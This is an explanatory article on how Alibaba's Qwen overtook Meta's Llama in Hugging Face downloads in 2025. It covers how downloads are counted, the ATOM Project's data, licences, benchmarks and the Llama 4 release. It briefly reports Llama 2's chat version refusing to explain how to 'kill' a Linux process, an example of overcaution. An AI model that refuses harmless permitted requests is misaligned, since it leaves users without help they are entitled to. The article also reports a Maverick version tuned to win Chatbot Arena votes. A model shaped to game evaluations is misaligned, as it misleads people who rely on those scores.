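# How Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in Hugging Face downloads in 2025

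## Open-weight models, Hugging Face and how a download is counted

Qwen and Llama are families of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes Qwen, and Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, makes Llama. Both companies let anyone download their models, chiefly from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Llama had the highest running total of downloads there until Qwen passed it in September 2025, according to the ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models that compiles download records.

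A download in these records is a request to one of Hugging Face's servers. The request may come from a person or from a program that repeats it every few minutes. A single request may also fetch a model that a million people later use.

### What an open-weight model is

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred million (M) to many hundreds of billions (B). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on machines they control, and customers use these closed models over the internet. Closed models therefore never appear in download rankings,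 however many people use them.

Newspapers often call Qwen and Llama "open source", which is a stronger claim than "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI model to come with enough detail about its training data for others to build an equivalent. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none met this requirement. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs and found that models with disclosed training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The missing data hardly matters to someone who just wants to run a model, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

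Licences are a separate question. A developer can publish the parameters and still restrict what people do with them, as Meta did with Llama.

In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the Interconnects essay that launched the ATOM Project in August 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives several reasons to download a model instead of using a closed one online: low cost, flexibility and the freedom to modify it without sending data to a few closed providers. Public institutions can also adapt an open-weight model to local data under their own national law and run it on hardware inside their borders, as Hugging Face (2026) noted in its spring review of open-source AI. Academic researchers need the parameters because many experiments consist of changing them. According to Lambert, much of the 2025 research on training models by reinforcement (rewarding answers that a computer can check,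 as in mathematics) used Qwen models because they did well on tests of mathematics, coding and science. He was unhappy that American laboratories offered so few alternatives.

Changing a model's parameters produces a derivative model, and the original is called its base model. The most common kinds of change are fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. People upload the results to Hugging Face under their own names. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivative models in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By August, Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) put the figure above 300,000.

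A download of a fine-tuned Qwen model from another user's page can be credited either to Qwen or to that user. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use one or the other depending on the analysis. Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each uploaded model, so by default it credits the uploader.

### The two families

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers quickly adopted them as defaults, partly because, according to Interconnects, the sizes fitted on popular graphics processors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was for a time one of the few heads of a large American company to argue that the country should keep building open models.

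Alibaba's Qwen team published its first models in 2023. By August 2026 it had released more than 460, Fortune reported. The number is large because each model family comes in many sizes and versions. A single generation may include a model small enough to run on a phone and another that needs a rack of servers, each in a base version and an "Instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Each version of each size has its own Hugging Face page and download count, and a family's total is the sum of those counts.

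Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a public site for storing and sharing models. The Hub had 13 million users in 2025. It held 2.96 million public model repositories by the end of July 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to a summer study by Hugging Face reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Of these repositories, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

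### What the Hub counts

A repository is in effect a folder. For a mid-sized language model, it might hold several large parameter files, some files that tell the software how to split up text, and config.json, a small text file with the model's basic dimensions. If the Hub counted every file, one person fetching the whole folder would register as a dozen downloads. To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", as its *Models Download Stats* explains.

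The default query file is config.json, and the Hub uses three similar settings files for models that lack it. Some libraries have their own rules. For Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, the Hub counts every file whose name ends in .nemo. Developers of other libraries can propose a rule by submitting a change to the public code.

The Hub then adds one for every GET or HEAD request to a query file. These are two types of request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and programs use to communicate with web servers. A GET request retrieves the file itself, while a HEAD request retrieves only information about it, such as its size and version. Programs send HEAD requests to check whether the copy they already have is up to date. A machine that has kept Qwen on its disk for months can therefore add to Qwen's count whenever it starts the model, without downloading any parameters.

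Conversely, someone who downloads only the parameter files, without requesting config.json, may add nothing to the download count, as an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains.

Hugging Face has a special rule for GGUF, a format that packs a whole model, usually a quantised one, into a single file that runs on an ordinary laptop. It counts every GGUF file as a query file, because each file is complete in itself and the format isn't tied to a single library. A repository often offers the same model at several levels of compression, so a user who downloaded all eight GGUF files in a repository would add eight downloads. Hugging Face accepts the occasional overcount because most people download only one file.

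Hugging Face's public download figures for models can count the same user more than once. *Publisher Analytics*, its guide for organisations that publish models, warns that the figures are "not deduplicated by user". Organisations on the most expensive plan can buy logs of individual requests, which include scrambled user identities and whether each request was GET or HEAD, and use them to work out the number of distinct downloaders. The public sees only the raw total. Hugging Face has a stricter rule for datasets, the collections of text or images used for training. According to *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download, a step that the rule for models lacks.

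Hugging Face's own systems have also added to the counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model that had never been used already showed about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee replied that the hosted service for trying out models loaded them with the same command that users run, which raised the count, and offered to see whether the company could exclude such loads.

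Hugging Face's documentation included this counting rule by October 2024, and users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) still described it the same way in June 2026. Hugging Face therefore appears to have used the same rule before and after Qwen's cumulative downloads first exceeded Llama's.

### Thirty days and all time

The Hub keeps two download counts for each model. One covers the last 30 days, so it falls when interest fades. The other is the all-time count, which covers every download since the repository first appeared. A model family's cumulative total, the measure on which Qwen overtook Llama, is the sum of its models' all-time counts.

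Monthly and cumulative downloads can show different leaders for a long time. Suppose one model family leads by 60 million total downloads, but its rival starts gaining 10 million more than it each month. The rival leads in monthly downloads from then on, but needs six months to catch up in the cumulative total. When one family overtakes another in cumulative downloads, the monthly lead has therefore already changed hands.

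Some all-time download counts fell in June 2026, which should never happen to a cumulative total. A user who recorded the counters every day saw the figure for Qwen3.5-4B drop 8.6%, from 19,704,972 on 8 June to 18,001,904 on 13 June, and found the same pattern in another Qwen model and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hugging Face's staff called it a known issue that they were working on. The drops came about nine months after Qwen took the lead and don't directly affect that result, but they mean that calculating daily downloads by subtracting one all-time figure from the next can give negative numbers.

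### A worked example

Take an invented model, new on the Hub, with three users. Anna, a student, loads it once, on the first day. A software company has a test server that loads it 200 times a day, to check that each change to the company's code still works. A bank copies the model once, also on the first day, puts the copy on its own machines and offers it to a million customers. Assume that each load sends exactly one request for config.json. (In practice a first load may send a HEAD request and then a GET, and under the rule both count.)

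| User | 30-day count after 30 days | 30-day count after a year | All-time count after a year | All-time count at one download per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test server | 6,000 | 6,000 | 73,000 | 365 |
| Bank with a million customers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6,002 | 6,000 | 73,002 | 367 |

The bank's million customers don't add to the download count, because their questions go to the bank's machines and never reach Hugging Face. Nearly all the counted downloads come from the test server, which may serve no customers. If the bank instead downloaded the model again each time it started a new machine, its count would rise even though no more people were using the model.

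The last column applies the stricter method of Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download of each model per user per day. This method reduces the test server's count by a factor of 200 but leaves the bank's unchanged. Their data run from June 2020, when Hugging Face began recording downloads, to August 2025, and cover 851,000 models of every kind. They used separate filters for models that hardly anyone downloads and for old models that automatic software keeps requesting.

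These distortions would not change which family ranks higher if test servers and banks treated Qwen and Llama alike, because both totals would rise or fall in proportion. The comparison becomes unreliable if one family attracts more automated traffic than the other. Small models are the most likely to attract it because they take few resources to load repeatedly.

### How Lambert and Brand built the ATOM series

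Anyone can look up a public model's current download counts, but Hugging Face doesn't publish a regular history of them, so comparing Qwen with Llama over several years requires someone to assemble the data. Lambert and Florian Brand did this for the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), and their series is the main source for Qwen overtaking Llama.

They covered only part of the Hub. The August 2025 version used download histories for models from six developers: Meta, Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By early 2026, in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert was tracking 1,152 models, chosen as representative and all released after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The list grew to about 1,500 models that spring and a few thousand by the summer, when Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*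 announced a version of the charts that updates daily. The list is public.

The cut-off at ChatGPT excludes many downloads. BERT, a text-analysis model that Google published in 2018, is still among the most downloaded models in the Hub's history, but it is not in the series. The series also excludes image generators and the many derivative models that outside users upload. Family totals therefore omit downloads of a quantised Llama or Qwen from a hobbyist's page. Choosing "representative" models takes judgement, and another compiler would make different choices about borderline models. Since so few repositories account for nearly all downloads, those choices probably change the totals little.

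The download series combines two sources. From November 2023 to 10 July 2025, it uses a monthly history supplied by Hugging Face and excludes outliers, meaning sudden jumps too large to reflect ordinary use. After that, it uses daily snapshots of the counts, with no filter. The switch came only weeks before Qwen overtook Llama. The filter might have removed a burst of automated requests in spring 2025, but a similar burst in August would have stayed in the data. That would have moved the date of overtaking earlier if the requests were for Qwen models, or later if they were for Llama models.

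Each month label marks the first day of the month, so the point for September 2025 shows total downloads through the end of August. If one family first appears ahead at that point, it took the lead during August.

The cumulative totals may leave out downloads from before November 2023, when the monthly history begins. By then, people had been downloading Llama 2, released that July, for several months. The ATOM Project labels its charts "Cumulative Downloads, 2023-present", which doesn't make clear whether the first point includes those months or the count starts from zero in November. Hugging Face's records go back to 2020, so the earlier downloads could have been included. If they were left out, the series undercounts Llama more than Qwen, whose first models were newer and much less popular, and it puts the crossing somewhat too early. The error could hardly be large enough to reverse the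 order for good, since it would cover only a few months of 2023 downloads and the totals had reached hundreds of millions by the time the lines met.

Lambert and Brand have an interest in the result. The ATOM Project exists to persuade Americans to spend more on open models, and its best argument is a chart that shows China overtaking the United States. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, is one of the campaign's signatories. But the counts come from server records that neither Lambert nor Brand produced, and anyone can check the public list model by model. Lambert calls the download count "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

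## 2023 to March 2025: Llama's lead and the arrival of Qwen2.5

At the start of the ATOM series, in November 2023, the most popular open-weight models came from Mistral, a start-up in Paris. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) credits two Mistral models with giving Europe more than half of the tracked downloads in that first period. Meta took the lead after it released Llama 3 in April 2024. Alibaba published Qwen2.5, the generation that began Qwen's rise, in September 2024, while Llama's lead was still growing.

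### The first Llamas and their conditions

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023 under a research-only licence, so companies couldn't build products on them. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with a looser licence. According to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, the licence permits most uses, including commercial ones, but a service with 700 million or more monthly users needs separate permission from Meta.

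For that clause, Meta counted users in the calendar month before the release, June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The clause therefore excluded a few companies that already had more than 700 million users, while a start-up that reached that number later could keep using Llama 2. Meta kept the clause in later versions and moved the date forward each time.

Meta also required users to log in, fill in a form with some personal details, accept the licence and wait for approval before they could download a Llama model from its Hugging Face page. Any program that fetched the model afterwards needed a key from an approved account. Qwen's pages had no such form.

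Requiring a form and a key probably lowered Llama's download count somewhat. Programmers can set up an automated test more easily with a model that needs no key. Some people also re-uploaded Llama's files to pages without the form, and downloads of those copies don't appear in Llama's total.

### Mistral's short lead

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution with few conditions. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, reported that the model beat Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice its size, on every benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) they ran. In reasoning and comprehension, it did as well as they would expect of a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. Its advantage was smaller on factual knowledge, probably because a small model has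 less room to store facts.

People who compared answers without knowing which model had written them also preferred Mistral's chat version, though less decisively. By 6 October 2023 they had chosen it 5,020 times and Llama 2 13B 4,143 times, a 55% share for Mistral. Jiang and colleagues also gave an example of Llama 2 being too cautious. With Meta's recommended safety instructions, its chat version refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. It answered correctly without them.

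In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, also under the Apache 2.0 license. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each piece of text and so takes less computing power to run than its full size suggests. It performed better than Llama 2 70B, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025). Outside developers quickly built on Mistral's models. Hugging Face, for example, fine-tuned Mistral 7B into Zephyr, a chat model that competed with GPT-4 on some tasks.

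The ATOM series starts in November 2023, which makes Mistral's early position look a little stronger than it was. People had been downloading Llama models for nine months by then, and a chart that began in February would have opened with Llama ahead. Lambert and Brand name the first two Llama generations alongside Mistral's models as the foundations that developers used in 2023. But Mistral clearly led new downloads that winter, with models that were smaller than Llama 2's best, at least as good, and easier to license.

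### Llama 3 and the standard 8B model

Meta responded with far more training data. It trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama team's technical paper. The first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were meant for use in English. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1, which updated both models and added a third with 405 billion parameters. All three worked in at least eight languages and could take in 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long novel. Their Instruct versions could also call outside tools such as a search engine.

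Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the most widely used of these. By May 2026 it had 152.4 million lifetime downloads, the most of any model in the 7B to 9B class, a class that accounts for a third of the downloads Lambert and Brand track.

Size was one reason. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so an 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, or about 4 gigabytes if a user quantises it to half a byte per parameter. A good laptop can handle that. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, expected the 8B model to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware. The 405B model needs about 810 gigabytes in its original form, so Meta had to store it at one byte per parameter to fit it into a single server.

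The 8B model was also unusually good for its size, because Meta trained it on more text than would give the best model for the same training budget. That budget could have produced a better model if it had been spent on a larger one trained on less text, but a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. Meta trained the 8B model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each parameter, compared with 39 for the 405B model. It then used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in the last stage of training.

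Meta's own tests put the 8B model well ahead of Mistral 7B and mostly ahead of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model released shortly before:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.4 | 72.3 | 61.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 72.6 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5 | 76.7 | 53.2 |
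| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51.9 | 44.3 | 13.0 |

Meta's main comparison left out Qwen2, which Alibaba had released six weeks earlier.

Familiarity also helped Llama. Meta kept the design of Llama 3 close to that of its predecessors, so developers who had written software for Llama 2 had little to change. It chose a conventional dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token, because mixture-of-experts models were harder to train reliably. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), recounts that many Chinese laboratories had also started out by building on Llama.

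The licence also became more useful in July 2024. Until then, Meta had forbidden developers to use Llama's output to improve any other language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped this ban in version 3.1 but kept the 700 million limit. A company could now use the 405B model to write training examples for a small model of its own.

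Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, added 1B and 3B models for phones and other small devices, and 11B and 90B models that could interpret images. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* still requires anyone passing on the model to include an attribution notice, and users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Llama 3.3, released in December, was a single improved 70B model. The Llama 3 generations ranged from 1B to 405B (*LLMs4All*, 2025).

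| Release | Date | Parameters | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7B to 65B | No |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes, with the 700 million limit |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7B | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Under 50B | Yes |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Yes, with the 700 million limit |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Yes, with the 700 million limit |
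| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B to 72B | Depends on the size |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B, 3B, 11B, 90B | Yes, with the 700 million limit |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | Yes, with the 700 million limit |

### Qwen2.5

Alibaba had been releasing open-weight models since August 2023, but none of them, up to and including Qwen2 in June 2024, came close to Llama's popularity. Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024 as "what might be the largest opensource release in history". Lambert and Brand call the release a pivotal moment, after which developers increasingly chose Qwen as the base for their own models.

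The main series had seven sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Three, the 3B, 14B and 32B, had no counterpart in Qwen2. In its launch post, the Qwen team said that users wanted 3B models for mobile apps and models of 10B to 30B for finished products.

Those middle sizes filled a gap in Meta's range, since Llama 3 had no text-only model between 8B and 70B. Quantised to half a byte per parameter, a 70B model takes about 35 gigabytes, more than any ordinary gaming graphics card of the time could hold. A 32B model takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on the better cards. Someone with such a card who found Llama's 8B model too weak needed another developer's model, and Qwen now offered two in between.

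Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3. The models support more than 29 languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. The larger ones accept 128,000 tokens at once, like Llama 3.1, while the 3B model accepts about 32,000.

The benchmark comparison that attracted the most attention was Alibaba's, between its 72B model and Meta's 405B model. Alibaba reported scores above 85 on MMLU, above 85 on HumanEval and above 80 on MATH. Meta's own figures on the same tests were 87.3, 89.0 and 73.8 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 83.6, 80.5 and 68.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. By these numbers, Qwen's largest open model beat the similarly sized Llama on all three tests and beat a Llama more than five times its size on MATH. Each company tested its own models with its own methods, so a difference of two or three points means little.

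Independent figures from the research group Epoch AI support most of this. Its model pages list scores of 127 for Qwen2.5-72B and 128 for Llama 3.1-405B on its capabilities index, which combines results from 39 benchmarks. On the hardest MATH problems, Qwen solved 63% and Llama 50%. Alibaba's June 2024 model had solved 39%, so most of Qwen's mathematical advantage was new in this generation.

The small versions mattered more than the 72B to most people who downloaded models. Alibaba presented the 3B model, which scored above 65 on MMLU, as an example of how much knowledge now fitted into a few billion parameters. Mistral 7B had scored about 60 a year earlier with more than twice as many parameters.

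Alibaba also released versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming and mathematics. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens of programming-related data, and Qwen2.5-Math partly on exercises generated by its predecessor, Qwen2-Math. The mathematics model can work through a problem in words, write a program to solve it, or alternate between the two. The Decoder reported Alibaba's claim that the largest version of Qwen2.5-Math beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on several mathematical benchmarks.

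Alibaba released the 72B version of Qwen2-VL, its model for images and text, openly on the day it launched Qwen2.5. In January 2025 it released the successor, Qwen2.5-VL, in 3B, 7B and 72B versions. The same month it released 7B and 14B text models that could take in a million tokens (*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, 2025).

Alibaba kept some models closed, offering Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo only through its cloud service. The company conceded that even Qwen-Plus still trailed the closed American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some respects.

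### What the Qwen2.5 licences allowed

Five of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes were released under Apache 2.0, with no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden uses. The 3B and 72B models had their own licences. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Alibaba limited both to research, but it limited only the 3B.

| Size | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
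| 3B | Qwen Research License | Only with separate permission |
| 72B | Qwen License | Yes; separate permission needed above 100 million monthly users |

Qwen's Hugging Face page for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has the licence tag "qwen-research". The full licence text, which accompanies Hippius' copy of the model on another hosting service, grants rights "for non-commercial purposes only" and defines these as research or evaluation.

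Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers the 72B model, contains no such restriction. A business needs Alibaba's permission only if its product has more than 100 million monthly active users, the same threshold Alibaba had used since its first licence in August 2023. Anyone who uses the model or its output to train another model and then distributes that model must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

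For a fast-growing company, these terms were stricter than Meta's. Alibaba's limit was a seventh of Meta's and applied whenever a company reached it. A company with 50 million users when it adopted Qwen2.5-72B would need permission once it passed 100 million, whereas Meta's clause would not affect it however large it became. Qwen's reputation for easy licensing comes from the other sizes, especially the 7B, which competed directly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

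The research licence was an odd choice for the 3B, which Alibaba had made with mobile apps in mind. It doesn't seem to have deterred many people, since the Instruct version had 89.4 million lifetime downloads by May 2026. The count doesn't show how many of these were for research.

### DeepSeek's distillations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its quality and low cost surprised investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in a day than any American company had before. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, R1 appealed to users more because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes than because it was the best at everything.

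Still, R1 has 671 billion parameters, and few people own a machine that can hold it, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate examples produced by a larger one. DeepSeek used R1 to generate most of a set of about 800,000 worked answers, then fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on the set. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, the two smallest from the mathematics series. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

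DeepSeek also tried training a 32B Qwen model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers, without using R1's answers. That model solved 47% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, while the 32B model distilled from R1 solved 72.6%. For anyone with a modest budget, training a good small model on R1's answers was therefore the better approach, and Qwen2.5 came in more sizes than Llama did.

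The distillations did not count towards Qwen's download total, because DeepSeek uploaded them. The most popular of the larger ones, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million lifetime downloads by May 2026, more than the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Lambert and Brand assign each model to a country by the headquarters of the organisation that released it, so even the distilled Llamas count as Chinese in their regional totals. Qwen gained indirectly, from the publicity and from developers who downloaded its original models to repeat the method.

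### Qwen2.5 as a test model for researchers

The other new demand came from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The starting model must sometimes succeed, because there is nothing to reward if every attempt fails. Qwen2.5 was strong in mathematics and came in sizes small enough for a university laboratory to train. Academics could use the 3B model despite the restriction on it.

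*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. The paper attributed the difference to habits Qwen had before the training, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that wasn't working. Llama caught up if it was first trained on examples of these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

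Once many laboratories were using the same model, others had a reason to use it too, because they could compare their results. In March 2025 a team led by ByteDance published DAPO, a revised training method, and reported that Qwen2.5-32B trained with it scored 50 on AIME 2024. Readers could compare this with DeepSeek's 47 because both teams had used a 32B Qwen model. If the ByteDance team had used a Llama model, it would have had to repeat DeepSeek's experiment on that model to show that its method was better.

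Later work gave a less flattering explanation for Qwen's success as a test model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the apparent learning in such experiments therefore came from ability Qwen had already acquired in its original training, and a method that worked on Qwen might not work on other models.

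It is hard to say how much researchers added to the download count. There are few of them compared with the tens of millions of downloads, but one experiment may load a model on dozens of machines and repeat this for every variation. Their papers may have led to more downloads than their experiments did, because other developers read them and chose the same model.

### The position in early 2025

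Lambert and Brand date Llama's largest lead in downloads to the first quarter of 2025. At the start of March, they counted 177 million cumulative downloads for American models, 97 million for Chinese models and 65 million for European models. The American total includes models from Google and Microsoft, and the Chinese total includes DeepSeek's, so the figures for Llama and Qwen alone were somewhat lower.

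These totals are much lower than Meta's. *Introducing Llama 3.1* already claimed more than 300 million downloads of all Llama versions by July 2024. The ATOM series covers only part of the Hub, and Meta presumably counted more broadly. Llama's real lead in early 2025 may therefore have been wider than the series suggests.

If Llama's cumulative lead was widest in the first quarter of 2025, Qwen must have been gaining downloads faster than Llama by about the end of March. Qwen2.5 had therefore begun to close the gap before Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April and Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April.

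## April to August 2025: the releases of Llama 4 and Qwen3

Meta and Alibaba each released a new generation of models in April 2025, 24 days apart. The smallest Llama 4 has 109 billion parameters and the smallest Qwen3 has 0.6 billion. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so Llama 4 had no model in the size range where most downloads occur.

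### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

Meta published Llama 4 on 5 April in two versions, Scout and Maverick. They were the first mixture-of-experts models Meta had built. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), some layers of Maverick contain 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, and one further block that processes every token. For each token the model picks only one of the 128 experts, so it uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time (its "active" parameters). The computer must still hold all 400 billion in memory, because the next token may need a different expert.

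| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest input (tokens) | Hardware, according to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109B | 17B | 10 million | One Nvidia H100, with 4-bit parameters |
| Maverick | 400B | 17B | 1 million | One server of H100s |
| Behemoth | Nearly 2,000B | 288B | Not announced | Not released |

The H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, costs tens of thousands of dollars. A standard server holds eight.

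Both models accept images as well as text. Meta trained them on more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice as many as it used for Llama 3. The training data covered 200 languages, although *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists only 12 as supported.

In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert asked why Meta was designing models the way Google and OpenAI did. A company that answers millions of chatbot questions pays for the computing behind every token, so a model with few active parameters saves it money. People who download a model usually serve far fewer users and run out of memory before computing power. Lambert thought the standard open model needed to be solid across many sizes, even if it wasn't the best one available, and that Qwen2.5 was already closer to this than Llama.

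### A licence with more conditions than its rivals'

Meta again used its own licence. Anyone who used Llama to make a new model had to begin its name with "Llama" and pass on the same licence, and commercial products had to display "Built with Llama". DeepSeek had just released its latest flagship under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions. Lambert thought that businesses running models on their own machines would be most sensitive to the extra legal risk.

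European companies faced another restriction, and commentators disagreed about its extent. Interconnects described it as a ban on using the models' vision features in the European Union, while *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, stated that European companies received no licence at all. Both Scout and Maverick accept images, so the clause could be read as covering only their vision features or both models entirely.

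### The Chatbot Arena dispute

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating, similar to a chess rating. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417, enough for second place. Meta didn't release that version.

Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the paired answers. The experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted the ratings for style. LMArena later tested the public version too, and it came 32nd. That ranking makes the result sound worse than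 it was, because many scores were close together and the same ranking put the older Qwen2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model.

LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that many benchmarks were easy to game and that Meta would rely mainly on how people used its products.

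An anonymous forum post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, made the more serious accusation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and "we would never do that", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He said quality was uneven because Meta had released the models so quickly that hosting companies still needed several days to get their software right.

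Yann LeCun later partly supported the critics as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. *'Results Were Fudged'*, a summary of his Financial Times interview, quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His remark implies that the practice extended beyond Arena, but it isn't an admission that anyone trained on the test questions.

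### How good the released models were

Independent testers found the public models respectable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Maverick 50 points and Scout 43 on an index of seven tests, against 53 for DeepSeek's V3. Scout's score was 36 until the company began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

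Llama 4 performed poorly on the long inputs that Meta had advertised. The fiction site Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a complicated story, including what each character knows at each point. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly and Scout 15.6%, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had said Scout could handle inputs eighty times as long. In one user's run of aider polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks, Maverick scored 16%, well below DeepSeek V3.

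These results would have been fine for a minor update. But Zuckerberg had told investors in January that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", a statement Willison also quoted.

### The Llama 4 models that never appeared

In the same January statement, Zuckerberg announced that "Llama 4 mini" had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in late April, he said that the 8B had been the most popular Llama 3 model and that a Llama 4 counterpart was coming, known inside Meta as "Little Llama". Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reported that he also promised news within a month about a Llama 4 model built for reasoning, but Meta released none of these models.

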